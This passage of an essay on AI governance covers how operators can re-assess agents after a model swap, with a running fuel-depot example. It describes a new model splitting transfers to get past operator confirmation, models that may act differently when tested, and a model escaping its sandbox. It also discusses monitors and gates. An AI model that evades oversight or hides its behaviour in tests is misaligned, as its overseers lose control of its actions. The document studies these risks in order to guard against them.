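A model swap after those dates could affect an old system more than a new one. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A recital in the original Act treats "significant change" as equivalent in substance to substantial modification. If a model swap counts as such a change, the first swap after the relevant date would bring the old system under all the high-risk rules at once.

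This gives operators a reason to upgrade just before the deadline, or to keep an old model for as long as its developer offers it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have less room to delay, because they must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they upgrade.

The Act would not apply to the depot as described, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. Even a civilian version might not count as high-risk, because Annex III lists gas but not petrol.

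### What makes model developers assess again

Developers of the most capable models have separate duties under the AI Act, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, describes one way to comply. Its safety chapter requires developers to give the EU's AI Office a model report explaining why the model's most serious risks are acceptable, and to update the report when that explanation no longer holds.

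California's SB 53, a law on frontier models that took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report with each major release. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have their own frameworks. The table lists the events that lead to a new assessment or report.

| Rule | Triggering events |
|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Any development that seriously undermines the case for accepting the risks, such as further training, new tools, more computing power per answer, new integrations or a serious incident; for a developer's most capable models, also every six months, with exceptions |
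| SB 53 | Release of a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | A fourfold rise in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), or six months of accumulated improvements after training |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Completion of a post-training run |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | A new frontier model for release; an agentic system that substantially advances the frontier; a significant change in how an existing model is deployed; an unexpectedly large gain from a small update |

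The entries for Anthropic and Google DeepMind are incomplete because they list only the triggers that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite from the 2026 versions of the companies' frameworks. Anthropic's thresholds go back to its October 2024 policy, and since February 2026 the company has also committed to publishing risk reports every three to six months. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also required a further assessment when a later version of a model had meaningful new capabilities.

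In every row, the trigger is an action by the developer, so an operator's decision to replace Model A with Model B doesn't reopen an assessment. Under SB 53, for example, deploying a model means making it available to others, which the depot doesn't do.

The Code's reference to integrations comes closest to covering operators. If many companies began to let a model control machinery, its developer might have to update the report, but one depot doing so would hardly be enough. The developer will have assessed Model B before releasing it, but that assessment will have covered extreme harms, such as help with biological weapons, and the developer won't have known about the depot's 50-cubic-metre rule.

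### The case for watching the scaffold

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that these frameworks schedule re-assessment mainly around training events and therefore miss changes to the scaffold. This fairly describes the triggers they cite from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It fits OpenAI less well, because its framework also covers changes in deployment and, as they acknowledge, new agentic systems. The Code of Practice explicitly lists new tools and integrations.

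The paper also notes that developers already test models in good scaffolds. Google DeepMind tries to anticipate the systems people will build with a model, and OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound. The paper identifies a gap in the timing of assessments, because an agent can rewrite its scaffold between two of them while its model stays frozen.

One example is a coding agent that cannot check its repairs because one test fails at random. The agent writes a small script to isolate the fault, and in later rounds it can use the script to check repairs it could not check before.

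The mathematical result behind the argument is simple. Suppose each round t of revision raises a quality score by η_t on average, starting from V₀, and the score can never exceed B. The gains then satisfy

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀,

so they must shrink towards zero. An agent that starts at 0.6 with a ceiling of 0.9 can gain 0.05 per round for at most six rounds. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues checked the proof with the program Lean. The other half of their result describes gains that never fade, which would require a quality score with no maximum.

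To apply this to a frozen model, they assume that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of changes the agent can make, and that a model W has a highest achievable quality, V*(W), whatever scaffold it builds for itself. If both assumptions hold, improvement must eventually stop if the model is frozen, but it may be uneven until then.

No direct evidence supports either assumption. The paper proposes an experiment, which the researchers have not run, that would test the same model with four scaffolds: one with no tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that lets the agent write and keep its own tools. For each scaffold, the researchers would count how many tasks the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If the count stayed the same, an audit of the model alone would miss nothing on those scaffolds.

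The data the researchers did collect are more informative about changing the model. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet the same 55 software problems in the same scaffold and counted a problem as solved if at least 60 percent of its tests passed. Haiku solved 44 to 49 percent and Sonnet solved 85 to 89 percent. Changing the feedback the agent received between rounds had no detectable effect, although the experiment was too small to rule one out. In 401 real programming sessions, the share of changed code that remained as a net addition or deletion was about the same for Opus and Sonnet, but programmers had chosen the model and may have given Opus harder work.

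The coding experiment covers two models from one company and measures solved problems, not control over hazards. It is still a reason to take model swaps seriously, as is the second assumption, since an upgrade may raise the ceiling V*(W). The paper advises programmers to upgrade the model before adding more agents.

In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues say that an audit needs to look at both the scaffold and the checkpoint (a saved version of a model), so the title overstates the conflict with concern about model swaps. They object that developers already watch the model and neglect the scaffold. For an operator, however, the training events that prompted the developer's assessment may have happened months before the swap, and nothing prompts the operator to assess the new combination after changing either the model or the scaffold.

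### Sorting changes in advance

Some regulators reduce repeated reviews by deciding in advance which changes are acceptable. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices through predetermined change control plans, which Congress authorised in December 2022. A manufacturer submits the plan along with its device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new submission.

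The FDA's December 2024 guidance for AI-enabled devices says a plan for changes should describe the changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The changes must keep the device within its intended use and should be specific enough for the manufacturer to verify. The guidance is mainly about retraining and has no special rule for replacing a rented general-purpose model with its successor.

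A manufacturer could perhaps include such a swap in its plan if the task is narrow. For software that only marks suspected fractures on X-rays, the plan could require any new model to find at least as many fractures, with no more false alarms, on a fixed set of images. A plan to install "the latest model" in an agent that chooses its own actions would be too vague. Without a suitable plan, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness generally needs a new submission.

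FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, addresses AI models directly. Its 2025 rules on significant change notifications divide changes into types according to the review they need:

| Type of change | What the cloud provider must do |
|---|---|
| Routine recurring | No notification |
| Adaptive | Notify agencies within ten business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Notify agencies at least 30 business days before starting |
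| Change of security category | Obtain a new assessment |

FedRAMP's examples of adaptive changes include adding models to an approved AI service without exposing federal customers' data to new services. Replacing a model within the same service would probably be adaptive too. An AI feature that handles federal data in a new way is transformative.

This makes sense for data security, which is FedRAMP's concern, because a new model on the same servers may not send data anywhere new. But it gives little protection against growth in effective authority. An agency's agent could run on the new model for two weeks before the notice arrived, and the provider would not need to mention in it what the agent can now do. If an agency switches its agent between two models the service already offers, the cloud provider has nothing to report.

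### Who would re-assess a gas store?

In an invented example set in the EU in 2029, a utility operates an agent that is meant to keep the pressure at a gas storage site within safe limits. The vendor that sells the agent assessed it as a high-risk system but did not plan for a new model in that original assessment. A more capable model then replaces the old one. Like the depot's new model, it works in steps so small that the operator no longer has to confirm them.

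On these facts, the swap is probably a substantial modification, because it affects compliance with the human oversight requirement. Who has to carry out the new conformity assessment depends on who made the change:

| How the model changes | Who must re-assess |
|---|---|
| The vendor installs it in an update | The vendor |
| The utility selects it in the settings | The utility, which becomes the provider |
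| The model's developer moves an alias | Unclear, but probably the vendor |

For most uses in Annex III, including gas supply, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no outside body would have to check the result. If the utility had changed the setting, it would have to show that a system it did not build meets the requirements. It could ask the vendor for technical documents, but the vendor may never have tested that model.

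The alias is the hardest case. Article 25 refers to any "third-party" who makes a substantial modification, which, read literally, could include the model's developer. It is more reasonable to hold the vendor responsible, provided it learns of the change, because the vendor chose to build its product on an alias and the developer may not know that the gas store exists.

The vendor can arrange in its contract to be notified of a new model. Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, and the 2026 amendments added fines for failing to do so. The article doesn't specifically mention notice of a new model, so the vendor would have to ask for it.

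## How can a new model be re-assessed, and what old evidence still counts?

An operator who has to re-assess an agent after a model swap usually has months of records of the old model at work. Applying those records to the new model would save a lot of testing, but *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that an operator planning a change to an agent could draw no firm conclusions about a new model from existing logs. The logs were useful for judging a new rule around the same model.

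### Replaying old logs

The agents in the main experiments worked on programming tasks in a sandbox, and harm meant breaking a stated policy, such as a ban on network access. A second model, the monitor, scored how risky each tool call looked. A gate could use the score to allow the call, refuse it or end the run. The researchers first logged complete runs, or episodes, with a gate that allowed every call. A program could then replay an episode under a proposed change by feeding the recorded inputs to the new rule and looking for the first decision that differed from the log.

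Suppose an episode has four steps with risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, and a new gate acts on any score above 0.94. The log shows what would happen in the first two steps. At the third step the new gate would step in, and the log may not contain what follows. Zhao and colleagues therefore sort episodes into three groups:

| Group | Under the change | Source of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
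| Agree | The agent acts exactly as logged | The log |
| Stop | The episode ends early | The log up to the stop, plus a stated assumption about what follows |
| Continue | The agent carries on along a path that nobody has recorded | New runs, similar logged cases or worst-case limits |

The harm rate after the change is the sum over the groups:

P(harm) = P(harm, agree) + P(harm, stop) + P(harm, continue).

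In the largest experiment, the researchers logged 7,200 episodes and considered a gate that would refuse risky calls but let the agent try again. The gate would never have acted in 4,271 episodes, 387 of which involved harm. It would have refused a call in the other 2,929, and the researchers could not tell from the log how the agent would have responded. Based on the log alone, the harm rate with the gate could have been anywhere from 10 to 45 percent.

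The researchers restored the sandbox to the moment of each refusal and let the agent continue. This added 730 harmful episodes. In another 23, the refusal came at the last step, after the harm had already happened. The estimated harm rate was therefore (387 + 23 + 730) / 7,200, or 15.8 percent, compared with 16.5 percent in a live test of the gate. For this gate and a second one together, the restarts needed 15 percent as many agent calls as the live tests.

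Given the same inputs and random seeds, the original model reproduced all 99 logged episodes in this test, but the new model reproduced none. Zhao and colleagues therefore could not estimate the new model's harm rate from the log and would have had to rerun every episode from the first step.

The result shows that exact replay can't transfer the old model's record to the new one, but not that the new model is more dangerous or behaved very differently in ways that matter for safety. Replay requires an exact match, and the researchers got almost no matches even when they kept the same model and changed only how the computer did its arithmetic. One such change left 2 matching episodes out of 99, and another left 1.

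All the agents came from one family of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and none was trying to evade oversight. Most experiments used the programming sandbox, with a simulated airline booking system as a second setting. Two models might agree more often on a task with only a few possible actions.

Old logs are still useful for choosing test cases because they contain the orders and awkward situations the agent has faced. They can also supply realistic starting points. In one experiment, a second agent took over a half-finished task and broke the policy in 11.5 percent of runs. When the researchers tested it from a clean start, the rate was 17.8 percent. When they tested it from a saved copy of the first agent's workspace, the rate was about 11.8 percent. A new model at the depot will also take over tanks and orders partway through, so its tests should start from the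 state its predecessor left them in.

### The cost of starting again

Suppose the depot's engineers want 95 percent confidence that the new model causes harm in less than 1 percent of tasks. They run n independent simulated tasks and see no harm. If the true rate were 1 percent or higher, the chance of this result would be at most 0.99ⁿ, so they need

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1.

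They therefore need 299 harm-free episodes. The number grows quickly for rarer harms. The last column uses the earlier assumption that the depot performs 2,000 tasks a year.

| Harm rate to rule out | Harm-free episodes needed | Time in ordinary operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 8 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 18 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 150 years |

A test that allows no harmful episodes needs 299 episodes, but it fails many acceptable models. A model with a true harm rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, would pass only 22 percent of the time. A test that allows one harmful episode needs 473 episodes.

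Independence is also hard to achieve. If the engineers run one order 299 times with different random seeds, they learn little about other orders. They need a varied sample of situations, either in roughly the proportions the agent will meet or with more of the dangerous ones.

With the old model, the depot had one overfill per 100,000 tasks. The engineers could hardly confirm such a low rate by watching for overfills, even in a fast simulator, unless the simulator reproduced rare events very accurately. Looking for a change in control takes much less testing. If the new model splits large orders in 30 percent of runs, nine runs give a 96 percent chance of seeing at least one split, so the engineers could have found their problem in an afternoon.

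### Reducing authority until new evidence exists

An operator also has to decide what the agent may do while the tests are under way. Shajari proposes in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* that a program should reduce the agent's authority as soon as the evidence for it no longer applies. (Authority here means what the agent should be allowed to do.)

The proposal separates whether evidence is valid from whether it is applicable. A test report on Model A is still a true record after Model B arrives, but it no longer describes the system in use. A piece of evidence e counts at time t only if

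Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ),

where Xₜ is the current state of the system, including its model version. The program keeps a graph of what depends on what. In Shajari's trading example, one path through the graph is

model M₁ → evaluation e₁₇ → claim that the model is reliable → permission to trade live.

When someone replaces M₁ with M₂, the program follows the arrows and finds that e₁₇ no longer applies. If no other evidence supports the claim, the claim lapses. The owner's policy then determines which permissions the agent loses. In the example, the agent may still analyse securities and make recommendations but can't place orders. New evidence can restore its authority, up to a limit the owner has set.

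Actions already waiting in a queue need separate treatment. The program gives each state of the agent's authority a number and attaches the current number to every approval. If an order is approved under number 41 and the agent's authority then shrinks, the number becomes 42 and a checkpoint rejects the order. At the depot, this could stop a transfer approved before the swap but not yet started.

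Shajari also describes three responses for agents that change themselves by learning, and they would suit a model swap equally well. The operator can restrict the agent to a sandbox or to actions that a person approves, let it keep only the authority that applicable evidence still supports, or leave its authority unchanged if the old evidence explicitly covers the new version.

A prototype built on an open-source trading program, with a simulated broker, followed these rules. Replacing the model reduced the agent's authority, though Shajari doesn't report by how much. When market conditions changed in a test, the maximum order fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and the agent lost permission to trade live. It regained the higher limit and the permission when the market returned to normal. Changing a dashboard's colour theme had no effect. The checkpoint also rejected an outdated order before it reached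 the broker.

These tests confirm that the program does what its designer intended, but they don't measure whether it prevents losses. The paper also describes a gradual expansion of authority without demonstrating it. The same evidence can lead to very different results under different policies. After the same change, a cautious policy allowed orders of up to $1,000 with no live trading, while a bolder one allowed live orders of up to $5,000.

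The graph is the weak point for the depot, because nobody had recorded that the claim "no bulk movement without the operator" depended on Model A's inability to count. Without an arrow for that dependency, the program would have left the claim in place when Model B replaced Model A.

### Suspending the agent

A stricter rule avoids this problem by keeping none of the old evidence. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes that banks keep a live inventory of their agents and let an agent run only while the inventory lists it as validated. When the underlying model changes, the bank suspends the agent, discards its behavioural baseline and repeats the validation. The bank can't waive these steps for agents in the top two of three risk tiers.

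The baseline comes from the agent's written reasoning. During validation, a program turns each sample of reasoning into a vector and averages the vectors. Later it measures how far recent reasoning has moved from that average. A new model may phrase the same reasoning differently, which could cause false alarms or hide a real change. The bank therefore collects new samples after each model swap, and people review a tenth of them. It collects at least 500 samples for an agent in the highest tier, 200 in the middle tier and 50 in the lowest.

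The bank's system detects a model swap by checking the provider's current model version every hour for the highest tier, every day for the middle one and every week for the lowest. An agent could therefore run on an unreviewed model for up to an hour in the highest tier, or up to a week in the lowest, before anyone suspended it. At the depot, an hour might be long enough to overfill a tank, so pinning the version would be safer than checking for changes.

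The tiers themselves can go out of date. An agent's risk score is

R = 0.6 × I × A + 0.4 × T,

where I rates the possible harm from 1 to 10, A rates autonomy from 1 to 5, and T adds up points for its tools. The highest tier starts at 28.5 and the middle one at 15.2. Suppose an assessor gives the depot's agent 10 for harm and 8 for its tools. With Model A, the assessor might rate autonomy at 1, because the record says that a person approves every bulk movement. The score is then 9.2, in the lowest tier. With Model B, most transfers go ahead without review, which fits an autonomy rating of 4 and gives a score of 27.2, in the middle tier.

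If the depot used its old tier to review Model B, the agent would get only a check on the distribution of its outputs, and the ban on waivers would not apply. The assessor should therefore redo the autonomy rating before choosing the tests. Even the tougher tests for the highest tier, which include extreme values for each tool setting, might miss the split transfers.

Narayanan and Nagaraj tested parts of their framework in a simulation of 17 agents, with random vectors in place of a language model's reasoning. When they made one agent fail, the system blocked the six agents that depended on it and left the other ten running, which follows directly from the blocking rule. The monitor flagged all seven agents given artificial drift and no others. The simulation didn't include a change of model version, so the suspension rule remains untested.

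Suspending the agent protects better against unrecorded assumptions, but the depot would have to move fuel by hand during every review, and the staff might come to see the inventory as an obstacle. Reducing the agent's authority lets it continue some of its work. For an agent with a few well-understood hazards, a reduction is probably enough if the engineers start from the most restrictive setting and don't rely on the graph to identify lapsed claims.

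### A procedure for the fuel depot

Before any new model arrives, the engineers enter the current model in the configuration record as a controlled item, with its exact version, provider and reasoning settings, so that any change to it goes to the control board. They also pin the version and make the scaffold stop if the service returns a different model name.

Next they list every safety claim about the agent and ask what it depends on:

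| Claim | Old evidence | Does it count for Model B? |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffold asks for confirmation above 50 m³ | Tests of the scaffold's code | Yes |
| The high-level switch stops the pump | Inspections and trials | Yes, including the finding that it often fails |
| The operator catches 98 of 100 hazardous requests | Records of requests from Model A | Only partly, because the requests and the operator's habits may change |
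| The agent starts a hazardous transfer once in 1,000 tasks | Model A's logs | No |
| No bulk movement happens without the operator | Model A's conduct | No |

The depot originally missed the claim in the last row. An engineer can find such claims by asking of each one, "Would this still be true if the model were much better at planning?" Answering this doesn't require knowing anything about Model B.

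The engineers then remove permissions that the agent doesn't need. If its orders only involve three of the tanks, the interface should refuse transfers to the others. They also add the limit of 50 cubic metres of unconfirmed fuel per shift. They can replay Model A's log to see how often this limit would have triggered a call to the operator. They should do this before changing the model, because replay works only if everything else stays the same.

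Model B now goes into a simulator, inside the depot's own scaffold. The developer's tests of the model alone are not enough. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, argue that some risks remain after such tests and appear only in the workflow where the model will be used. Two kinds of run answer different questions:

- To measure authority, the engineers tell Model B to move as much fuel as it can without confirmation. They record how often it gets past the limit and by what route.
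- To measure behaviour, they give it ordinary orders under difficult conditions, such as a stuck gauge, a late delivery or an order that someone cancels halfway, and count the hazardous transfers it starts.

They also time the sequence. If a transfer and an outside delivery together can fill a tank in 30 minutes, an operator who checks the levels once an hour and needs five minutes to stop the pump will act in time in only 42 percent of cases. If that is too low, the depot needs more frequent checks or an alarm, regardless of the model's test results.

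If the results are good, the depot restores authority in stages:

| Stage | What Model B may do | Before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposals only | Plan transfers while Model A does the work | Engineers compare the plans and find no new route to an overfill |
| 2. Full confirmation | Carry out transfers that the operator has confirmed | 299 varied tasks, mostly simulated, without a hazardous transfer |
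| 3. Normal use | Move up to 50 m³ per shift without confirmation | (Final stage) |

The engineers should check the operator's attention some weeks after the last stage as well, since trust may build slowly.

Throughout, the depot keeps the option of returning to Model A. It decides in advance what will trigger a return, such as a transfer that exceeds the shift limit, and it practises the switch. If engineers have changed the scaffold to suit Model B, Model A may no longer be safe in it, and the return is another swap that needs testing. *Masked Erosion*, by So and colleagues, found that a model can depend on a safeguard that another model doesn't need. Once the provider retires Model A, the depot's only fallback may be to operate the valves by hand.

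The logs from this work should also record when during an episode any harm occurred. With 300 logged episodes in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the upper bound on harm under a stricter gate was 6.4 percent if the log included this timing and 15.9 percent if it didn't. The extra field takes little effort to add and makes the next change to a gate easier to assess.

### Objections to re-assessing every swap

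Critics could say that frequent releases will turn such reviews into a formality. If a provider releases five models a year, the depot would have to run five rounds of tests, and a board that has approved four swaps without incident may barely read the fifth request. Staff under pressure might also repeat a failed test until the model passes. A model with a true harm rate of 1 percent has a 5 percent chance of passing the 299-episode test on a single attempt, but a 23 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

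This is a real danger, and requiring a full review of every agent at every upgrade would make it worse. The depot can skip some releases, though, as long as the provider still supports its current version. Automating the simulator runs makes them easy to repeat, and the board can agree on the tests and the number of attempts beforehand, as in the FDA's predetermined change plans. An agent that only orders stationery needs just a quick check. But the engineers can't automate the search for a new route to a known hazard, because a fixed set of tests contains only the routes that somebody has already thought of.

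Delay also does harm if the old model behaves worse than the new one. Under the favourable estimate, Model B halves the overfills, so each month of delay adds about 0.0008 expected overfills. Under the less favourable estimate, it multiplies them by five, so each month of early use adds about 0.0067, eight times as many. With these figures, waiting is better unless the engineers are at least 89 percent sure of the favourable estimate.

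The depot could also do better than waiting by installing Model B immediately and having the operator confirm every bulk movement. Even on the less favourable estimate, Model B starts only a tenth as many hazardous transfers as Model A, so the depot would have a tenth as many overfills if the operator checks as carefully as before. If the operator becomes less careful, the depot would still have fewer overfills than with Model A as long as the operator catches more than 80 of every 100 hazardous requests, compared with 98 before. The objection is therefore much weaker for agents whose authority an operator can reduce, but just as strong where no person could confirm the actions in time.

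If a model recognises a test, the results may also fail to show how it will behave in use. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives some evidence that cues in a model's instructions affect its behaviour. They ran the same 400 tasks with a gate that ended risky runs, once with a notice about the gate in the agent's instructions and once without. The gate ended 181 runs with the notice and 153 without it, while harm occurred in 10 runs either way. The notice changed what the agent did, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the agent was anticipating the gate or just responding to different text.

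For this reason, the depot should give more weight to the tests of authority than to good conduct on ordinary orders, though a model could hold back in those tests too. Supervised work helps because the orders are real, but a model that behaves well under full confirmation may behave differently afterwards. Running more test episodes cannot remove this doubt, because the 299-episode calculation assumes the model acts the same way in tests and in use.

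The most persuasive objection is that operators should build safeguards strong enough for any model and stop re-assessing swaps. They should do this where they can, as with the shift limit at the depot. Repairing the high-level switch would probably prevent more fires than spending the same money on testing Model B.

Yet few agents have hazards that a single number can limit. An agent that writes software or answers patients needs enough freedom to be useful, and a limit that made every action harmless would remove most of the reason for upgrading. Operators can also be wrong about how strong a safeguard is, as OpenAI was about the sandbox that its long-running model escaped. A good outside safeguard therefore shortens the review of a swap but doesn't replace it. The engineers no longer need to estimate how often Model B would overfill a tank, but they still need to check that it can't move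 fuel in a way that bypasses the limit.
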